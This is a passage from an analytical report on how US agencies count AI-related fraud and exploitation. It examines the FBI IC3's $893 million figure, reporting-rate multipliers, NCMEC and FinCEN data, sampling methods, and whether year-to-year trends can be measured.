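The next table applies the different rates to the FBI's $893 million. The rows that use the FTC's range assume that AI-related losses have the same mix of sizes as losses in the FTC's database. If losses of $10,000 or more made up a larger share of the AI-related total, which is plausible given the high average loss, the low figure would be even closer to $893 million.

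| Basis | Multiplier | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reported losses only | 1 | $0.9 billion |
| Share of dollars reported to police, 2017 | 2.2 | $2.0 billion |
| FTC's low estimate | 2.4 | $2.2 billion |
| Pew's share of victims, 2025 | 3.8 | $3.4 billion |
| Share of victims who told police, 2017 | 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| IC3 official's estimate, 2018 | 8.3–10 | $7.4–8.9 billion |
| FTC's high estimate | 15.3 | $13.7 billion |
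| Reporting rates of 4–5% | 20–25 | $17.9–22.3 billion |

No official federal figure narrows this range. GAO reported in April 2025 that there was no government-wide estimate of the number of scams or the money lost to them. A year later, the FBI's report on 2025 still gave only reported losses. The FTC has continued to publish its ranges, but its data are hard to combine with the FBI's. In its December 2025 report, the FTC left IC3's complaints out of most of its analysis of older victims because IC3 uses different age groups.

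### Complaints that were filed but wrongly marked

Even a perfectly accurate reporting rate would correct only for complaints that nobody filed. The widow in the earlier example did not mention AI, so her complaint adds nothing to the FBI's AI-related losses, and multiplying those losses by 7.1 does not change that. The federation's method also turns the $25,000 lost to the nonexistent trading bot into $177,500 of "AI-enabled" crime.

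Correcting for all three problems requires adding the reporting rate to the earlier formula for precision and recall, with every rate measured in dollars:

Total lost to offenders who used AI = AI-related losses × precision ÷ (recall × reporting rate)

The federation's $6.3 billion is correct if 14 percent of the money appears in complaints and precision equals recall. If the 14 percent is right but precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.1, the total would be $31.9 billion. With a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, it would be $3.2 billion. These precision and recall values are invented, as before.

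The reporting rate in the formula should also be the rate for AI-enabled fraud, which may differ from the rate for fraud in general. Someone who fell for a convincing deepfake might feel less ashamed than someone who fell for a clumsy email, and be more willing to file a complaint. In that case, a multiplier based on all fraud would be too high. But if AI helps scammers keep victims from discovering the fraud, fewer victims would report it and the multiplier would be too low.

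## How do other counts record AI's part in crime?

IC3 learns about AI mainly from what victims write. Other organizations hear about crimes from technology companies, banks or investigators, who may see things that victims cannot. Their counts avoid some of IC3's errors but have others.

### Reports of child sexual exploitation

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and more than 400,000 for 2025.

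Victims file very few CyberTipline reports. Online companies sent about 99 percent of the 21.3 million reports, AI-related or not, that arrived in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent 170,193, including about 5,700 from victims. Federal law requires US companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it on their services.

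A company can sometimes see AI use that a victim would not notice, because it may have the user's prompts and uploaded files. But the reporting form has only one checkbox for "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick it for different reasons. A tick can mean that someone made an abusive image with AI, typed a prompt asking for one, or uploaded a real image as part of a prompt. It can also mean that a company found a real image in the data it had collected to train a model.

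NCMEC has sorted the 2025 reports by what they describe:

| What the report describes | Reports |
|---|---|
| Abuse material in AI training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, without text prompts | 145,000+ |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
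| A connection with AI, but too little information to tell how anyone used it | 200,000+ |

The last row contains about half of the reports. These may well involve AI, but they do not show what it did. The training-data reports have a different problem, similar to the one with the fake trading bot in IC3's count. They exist because of AI, but the person who abused the child or shared the image may never have used it.

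### Amazon's million reports

In an earlier version of the same web page, NCMEC gave a much higher total for 2025 of 1.5 million, including 1.1 million reports from Amazon AI Services that contained no actionable information.

Amazon had been scanning material from the public web for matches with known abuse images before training its models on it. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that it had deliberately set the scan to be over-inclusive. When people later reviewed the 1,098,047 reports, Amazon found that 99.6 percent were false positives. It retracted all but the 4,376 that contained confirmed abuse material.

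Subtracting the retracted reports from 1.5 million leaves about 406,000, which fits the current figure of "more than 400,000". NCMEC does not explain the revision on its page, but the retraction is almost certainly the reason. NCMEC also raised the number of reports with an unclear use of AI from 133,000 to 200,000. This roughly closes a gap in the earlier version, where the categories added up to about 70,000 less than the total.

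The error was public for months. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) gave a total of 440,419 reports for the first half of 2025, apparently more than NCMEC now counts for the whole year. The New York Times had reported 485,000 for the same six months, including 380,000 from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn calculates that at least 78 percent of those 485,000 reports involved no AI-generated abuse material.

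NCMEC could not easily have checked the reports. Amazon had not sent the files, and the head of the CyberTipline said the missing details made it impossible to trace where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Childlight, a child safety institute, also warns that reporting practices can make it look as if there has been a surge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

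IC3's complaints come from so many people that a single filer is unlikely to distort the count this much, though a badly chosen keyword could.

### What NCMEC's staff find in the files

NCMEC also counts individual images and videos, which its own staff can label as AI-generated. Staff applied that label to more than 158,000 files between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies flagged just over 11,000, although the form has let them flag individual files since October 2023. Even if staff agreed with all of those flags, companies caught only about 7 percent of the files that staff identified.

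That 7 percent is a rough measure of the companies' recall, and nobody has a similar measure for IC3's label. It depends on the staff's judgments being correct, and NCMEC does not give an error rate for them. Staff can at least see the picture, while an IC3 analyst usually has only a victim's description.

The count of reports and the count of files also measure different things. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, AI-related reports include chats and other activity in which AI was "connected to the exploitation in some way", so a report can count as AI-related without containing an AI-generated file.

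### Bank reports

US banks must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN (2024) said it had seen more reports since 2023 describing suspected deepfakes, often in identity documents that criminals had altered or created to pass a bank's checks. It asked banks to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in both the note to FinCEN and the narrative of such reports. Daniels (2024) explained in testimony to Congress that key terms help FinCEN and law enforcement find reports on a topic.

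Bank staff can inspect a forged passport or notice that one face appears on several applications. They may also detect a cloned voice used to get into a customer's account. But they usually don't see how a scammer persuaded a customer to send money. If the woman in the earlier example bought her $40,000 in cryptocurrency by bank transfer, her bank would see the transfer but not the deepfake video. A bank would also have no reason to use the term for a scam that involved only AI-written messages.

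The term records a suspicion, which may rest partly on indirect evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, lists warning signs that national authorities use. They include an internet address that does not match the customer's profile, several parties using one device, and withdrawals immediately after a deposit. These are good reasons to suspect fraud, but a criminal with stolen documents and no AI could produce all of them. FATF also notes that detection techniques can quickly become obsolete, so the number of tagged reports could fall because fakes have improved.

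FinCEN does not appear to have published how many reports include the deepfake term. A June 2026 copy of its list of *Financial Trend Analyses*, which are studies based on bank reports, includes none about deepfakes.

In September 2026, FinCEN reported 33,904 filings about suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, another kind of fraud that has a key term. The filings involved about $12.7 billion in financial activity. The count starts in September 2023, the month FinCEN issued its alert about these scams, so it is probably based at least partly on that term. It covers almost 28 months, yet IC3 received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 alone. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because one filing can cover many transactions. Still, a count of deepfake filings could be much lower than the number of victims, even if banks used their key term consistently.

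The Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) also discusses AI. It draws mainly on public Justice Department material, court documents and consultations, which can show that criminals use AI, but not how often. It cites IC3's own December 2024 warning for its statement that fraudsters use AI to create communications, identities and websites, so the statement does not independently confirm what the FBI says.

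### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC received more than 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026). These totals cover all fraud, whether or not anyone mentioned AI.

The roughly 200 complaints from the FTC's database that FedScoop described were about AI companies, so they are not a count of AI-enabled fraud either. A victim of a cloned voice would rarely know which company's software the caller had used. Searching the whole database for words such as "AI" and "deepfake" would produce a count more like IC3's, with the same mixture of real AI use, AI used as bait and passing mentions.

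Republicans on the House committee want to integrate more than a dozen federal complaint centers and have agencies use consistent terms. That would make counts from IC3 and the FTC easier to compare, but it would not help victims recognize AI.

### Investigations in other countries

FATF points out that deepfakes have no universally accepted definition, which makes it hard to compare countries. A police force that counts only fake faces and voices will report fewer cases than one that also counts AI-written messages, even if criminals in both countries behave the same way.

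FATF describes several investigations without naming the countries. In one, criminals simulated a video conference with senior executives of a multinational firm and got its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. In another, a government financial intelligence unit combined reports from banks and cryptocurrency businesses with complaints from the public. It uncovered a fake news broadcast that used deepfakes of well-known presenters to promote shares in a fraudulent company. Investigators found that the software came from a foreign supplier.

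This is far stronger evidence than a victim's suspicion, but it exists only for cases that someone investigated in depth. A count of such cases would include few false positives but miss the great majority of crimes involving AI, and it would overrepresent large or unusual frauds.

One of the countries is considering changes to its criminal code that would treat the use of AI as a distinct form of crime, and possibly as a reason for a longer sentence. Prosecutors would then have a reason to prove that an offender used AI, and courts could count the proven cases. That count would lag years behind the crimes and leave out offenders the police never catch.

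### Asking victims directly

The simplest way to improve IC3's count would be to add a question about AI to the complaint form. Every complainant would see the same question, so the count would depend less on who happened to mention AI and which keywords IC3 chose.

NCMEC's experience suggests that a single checkbox would not be enough. Asking complainants what the AI did and how they found out would be more useful. The first question would have separate answers for a cloned voice, a fake video or picture, written messages, and a product that the seller advertised as AI, as well as "don't know". On the second, the father who telephoned his daughter could give a much better reason for believing AI was involved than the job applicant who noticed odd lip movements.

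The widow who received love messages from a chatbot would still answer "no" or "don't know". The question might also prompt some people to suspect AI. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow more detailed reporting, but that the reports would only be as good as the information companies chose to provide. Victims' complaints would likewise only be as good as the information victims provided.

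### Checking a sample by hand

IC3 could learn a lot by having people read a random sample of the complaints it already has. Amazon's review shows how much such a check can change a count. Amazon's reviewers could look at the images themselves, whereas people reading IC3 complaints could establish only what the victims wrote. They could still separate complaints that describe AI as the scammer's tool from those about fake AI products and those that mention AI only in passing.

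Suppose reviewers read 400 randomly chosen complaints from the 22,364 with the AI label. In 240 of them, or 60 percent, the victim describes AI as something the offender used. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) = 0.048

The margin is 4.8 percentage points, so the share among all marked complaints is probably between 55 and 65 percent, or about 12,300 to 14,500 complaints. The margin for 400 complaints would be no more than about 4.9 points whatever share the reviewers found, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

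A sample of 400 would be far less useful for finding complaints that IC3 should have marked but did not. If 1 percent of the 986,233 unmarked complaints (about 9,900) described an offender's use of AI in words that IC3's search missed, a sample of 400 would contain about four of them.

If reviewers found four missed complaints in their sample, the total number missed could be anywhere from about 2,700 to 25,000. If IC3 marked about 13,400 complaints correctly, it could then have found between 35 and 83 percent of the complaints that describe AI use. Even if reviewers found no missed complaints, IC3 could still have missed about 7,400.

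The estimate of missed complaints is less accurate than the estimate of correctly marked ones because each complaint in the unmarked sample represents almost 2,500 others, while each one in the marked sample represents about 56. Finding one more or one fewer missed complaint in the sample therefore changes the estimate by thousands. To make the two estimates equally accurate, to within about 1,100 either way, reviewers would have to read more than 30,000 unmarked complaints.

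The descriptions are short, so reading 31,000 complaints at three minutes each would take about 1,550 hours, less than a year's work for one person. IC3 could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from investment and romance fraud, where missed cases are probably more common, and then weighting the results to represent all complaints. To estimate losses, reviewers should read all of the largest cases, because a random sample could easily miss the few that account for most of the total.

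Even a perfect reading of every complaint would not reveal AI that the victims never noticed, as in the widow's case.

### Examining messages and recordings

Investigators need the material that victims received to find hidden AI use. IC3 tells complainants to keep their evidence, so it could ask a random sample of them for messages, pictures and recordings. Specialists could then examine these cases whether or not the victim had suspected AI.

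The results would be uneven. Few people record their phone calls, so many cloned voices would leave nothing to examine. Software like that used in the Barracuda email study is much less reliable for one person's messages than for a large collection. Detection techniques go out of date, so specialists would need to keep testing them on recent fakes. Victims who sent their evidence might also differ from those who had deleted everything or did not want to revisit the fraud.

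Some AI-generated files contain a marker added by the company whose model made them. Amazon, for example, puts an invisible watermark in every image from its own image models and offers a way to check for it. Finding the watermark would be strong evidence that an image came from one of those models. An image without it could still be AI-generated, since the scammer could have used another company's model.

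### Evidence from scam operations

Computers and phones seized from a scam operation can provide the best evidence of how scammers work. They may contain accounts with AI services, drafts that workers pasted into a chatbot, or voice-cloning software. Investigators could match the scammers' phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallets to IC3 complaints and count how many had the AI label. This would give an estimate, for one operation, of the share of AI-related complaints that the label caught.

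Evidence from raided scam centers would not give an estimate for all fraud. According to the House committee, as many as 150 scam centers, with up to 300,000 trafficked workers, operate mainly in Southeast Asia. The few that police raid may be larger, more careless or less technically advanced than the rest. Investigators would also need the chat histories, because finding a chatbot account on a computer doesn't show that workers used it on every victim.

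### Surveying the public

A survey can reach victims who never file a complaint. The House committee cites a Gallup estimate that about 15 million Americans fell victim to fraud and scams in 2025, while IC3 received about a million complaints of all kinds. A survey that asked victims whether they had noticed AI and whether they had reported the crime could show whether people who notice AI are more likely to report, which anyone scaling up the FBI's $893 million to cover unreported crimes would need to know.

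The survey would have to be very large, since even the 2017 government survey found too few cases of investment fraud to estimate a reporting rate. Researchers could instead survey people who had reported an investment fraud, but then they would learn nothing about victims who had not. Either way, they would count only the AI use that victims noticed.

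## Can the count show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing?

The FBI's count cannot yet show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing, because it covers only 2025. In its three-year table for people aged 60 or over, the FBI gives a count of AI-related complaints for 2025 but only asterisks for 2024 and 2023, with a note that the descriptor "was not captured in these years". The three-year table for all ages has no row for AI.

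The asterisks for AI-related complaints in 2023 and 2024 do not mean zero complaints. Charity fraud also has asterisks for those years, and 662 complaints in 2025, although fake charities existed before then. IC3 probably received complaints that mentioned AI before 2025 but did not mark them.

### How the press described the figure

Some outlets reported growth anyway. Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* has "AI Fraud Rises" in its headline, although the article notes that the FBI had never included a section on AI-related fraud before. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, wrote that the FBI had tracked the "growing use" of AI in cybercrime, but cited only 2025 figures as support. AI use may well have grown, but a single year's total is not evidence of growth.

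Other outlets changed what the figure measures. The FBI's announcement, as published by HSToday, refers to "artificial intelligence-related complaints", which leaves open what AI had to do with them. The headlines were more definite:

- "AI-enabled scams", in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026)
- "AI-Driven Scams", in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*
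- "AI-powered scams", from Malwarebytes

All three phrases imply that the scammers used AI, and "driven" and "powered" suggest that the scams depended on it. A complaint about a trading bot that never existed fits the FBI's phrase but none of the headlines.

iDrop News' *FBI Says Cybercrime Cost Americans a Record $21 Billion in 2025* went further, attributing the $893 million to forged documents, cloned voices and deepfake videos. The FBI discusses such techniques under the heading "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams", but its tables do not show how much money criminals took with any of them. In Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), AI-related scams "accounted for" the 22,364 complaints, as if they were a separate kind of crime.

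Some articles were more careful than their headlines. PYMNTS said in its first sentence that the complaints "contained references to" AI. SecureWorld used "AI-Enabled Fraud" in its headline but explained the label's limits.

The difference between "AI-related complaints" and "AI-driven scams" will matter more once there is a second year of data. If losses in AI-related complaints double, a reader who remembers $893 million in "AI-driven scams" will naturally conclude that AI-driven scams have doubled.

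### How the count could double without more crime

Suppose IC3 receives 200,000 complaints a year about crimes in which the offender used AI. In the first year, 5 percent of the victims mention AI, and in the second year 10 percent do, perhaps because they have read more about deepfakes. If IC3 marks these complaints without error, its count rises from 10,000 to 20,000, although the amount of crime is the same.

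The table below compares this with two other possibilities for the second year. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Complaints in which the offender used AI | Victims who mention AI | IC3's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Same crime, more victims mention AI | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 |
| Twice the crime, same share mention AI | 400,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| More crime, but AI is harder to notice | 300,000 | 3% | 9,000 |

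A count of 20,000 could therefore mean that AI-enabled crime doubled or that it did not change. The count could even fall while the crime increased, if fakes improved and more victims never recognized them.

The earlier formula for precision and recall can be adapted to compare two years. If each change is expressed as the second year's value divided by the first year's, then:

Change in AI-enabled complaints = change in count × change in precision ÷ change in recall

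The count can double without any growth in AI-enabled fraud. This would happen if the share of victims of such fraud who mention AI in their complaints rose from 5 to 10 percent, while the share of counted complaints that actually involved AI stayed the same.

The formula also shows that an inaccurate count can reveal a trend. If IC3 missed 90 percent of cases every year, and the same share of its labels were wrong every year, the count would still rise and fall with the number of AI-enabled complaints. This holds as long as the error rates stay the same, but there are several reasons to expect them to change between 2025 and 2026.

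### What could change the 2026 figure

Publicity could lead more victims to mention AI, whether correctly or mistakenly. The FBI and the American Bankers Association's foundation released a guide to spotting deepfake scams in September 2025, too late to influence complaints filed earlier that year. The annual report and its press coverage followed in April 2026. IC3's July warning about fake videos of FBI officials brought more coverage, including SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). The videos could slightly lower the count, because complaints filed on the fake IC3 websites they promote never reach the FBI.

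A change in IC3's own procedures could have a larger effect. Adding "deepfake" to the keywords, or a question about AI to the form, would raise the count immediately. The 2025 figure may also cover less than a full year. If IC3 began labeling in July 2025 and did not label earlier complaints, the count for the first full year would be about twice the 2025 figure even if nothing else changed.

IC3 has already changed another label in a way that makes the years hard to compare. "Crimes Against Children" was a crime type in 2024, with 4,472 complaints, and became a descriptor in 2025, with 7,239, or 62 percent more. The change itself could have raised the count, because a complaint can have only one crime type. In 2024 IC3 had to count the blackmail of a child as either extortion or a crime against a child, but in 2025 it could count the case as both. The FBI avoids the comparison in its main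 three-year table by putting an asterisk under 2025, but its table for people aged 60 or over lists 26, 25 and 94 complaints for the three years without noting the change.

A category can change in unexplained ways even when its name stays the same. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, almost 17 times as many, while phishing complaints across all ages fell by more than a third. A change in how IC3 classified complaints or recorded ages seems a more likely explanation than such a large change in crime.

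The count would also rise if people filed more complaints overall, especially about investment fraud, which has the highest share of AI-related complaints. Investment complaints rose 52 percent between 2024 and 2025. If each crime type had had the same share of AI-related complaints in 2024 as in 2025, the FBI's 2024 totals would have included about 10,350 AI-related complaints. The crime-type table for 2025 lists 13,496, so the count would have risen 30 percent even though victims of each type of crime were no more likely to mention AI.

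This is not an estimate of the real 2024 number, since nobody knows how often victims mentioned AI that year. But it does show that AI-enabled fraud can grow in total or as a share of all fraud. If the additional complaints came from additional fraud, the total would have grown, but the share might not have. If more victims were simply reporting fraud, there might be no growth in either.

Losses are an even less reliable sign of growth, because a few large cases can change the total. Phishing losses rose from $70.0 million in 2024 to $215.8 million in 2025, while complaints fell 1 percent. Over the same period, losses from undelivered goods and unpaid sales fell 36 percent, while complaints rose 14 percent.

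### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

IC3's label may also be renamed in the report on 2026. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order applies to websites, public communications and reports, among other documents.

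The FBI has started using the new term. On 30 November, its Jacksonville office warned holiday shoppers about scammers using "super intelligence (SI) technologies", according to Newsroom America's *FBI Jacksonville Warns Holiday Shoppers as Scams Cost $503 Million Nationwide* (2026). IC3 also used it on 5 December in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning about automated hacking.

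These warnings show that the FBI has changed its public vocabulary, but not whether IC3 has renamed the descriptor or changed how it marks complaints. The order covers reports, so the next Internet Crime Report could well have a row called "SI Related". The 2025 report can keep the old name because, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), agencies do not have to alter documents they have already issued.

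A new name alone should not affect the count. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That meaning could change, because the order also requires the president's science adviser to propose legislation on a definition.

A change in IC3's keywords is a greater risk to the count. Most victims will probably go on writing "AI", and Giella reports that California, the state with the most IC3 complaints, has told its own agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". If IC3 replaced its old keywords with "super intelligence" and "SI", the count could fall sharply. If it kept the old keywords and added the new ones, it would count complaints from victims who had adopted the government's wording, but a crude search for "SI" could match the Spanish word for "if".

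The Jacksonville warning contains no count of AI-related complaints for 2026. Its figure of $503 million in losses from undelivered goods and unpaid sales comes from the 2025 report. If the FBI keeps to the same schedule, it will publish full 2026 figures in April 2027.

### What a sound comparison would need

To compare 2025 with 2026, IC3 would have to label complaints by the same rule for both full years. Readers could check this if IC3 published the rule, including the keywords and the date labeling began. If IC3 still has the text of complaints from 2023 and 2024, it could also apply the rule to them to get the missing counts.

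IC3 may have good reasons to improve its keywords. If it changes them, it could apply both the old and new lists to the 2026 complaints. Suppose the old list finds 24,000 complaints and the new one finds 30,000. Comparing 30,000 with the 22,364 from 2025 would suggest growth of 34 percent, but using the old list for both years gives growth of only 7 percent.

The FBI should also publish each category's share of all complaints and losses alongside its totals, because a total can rise while the share barely changes or falls. This happened in 2025 with cryptocurrency, for which the FBI has figures back to 2017. Cryptocurrency complaints rose 21 percent, but complaints of all kinds rose 17 percent, so cryptocurrency's share rose only from about 17.5 to 18 percent. Cryptocurrency losses rose 22 percent, but their share of all losses fell from about 56 to 54 percent.

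The AI-related share of complaints within each crime type would be more useful than one overall share, which could rise just because investment fraud made up more of the complaints. Publishing the median loss each year would help readers tell a general increase in losses from a few very large cases.

Even under a fixed rule, the comparison would show only whether victims mentioned AI more often. To find out whether what they said about AI had changed, IC3 would have to repeat the earlier sample check every year, and 400 marked complaints might not be enough. If reviewers found that victims described AI as the offender's tool in 60 percent of one year's sample and 65 percent of the next, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6.7 percentage points, so the 5-point rise could be due to chance.
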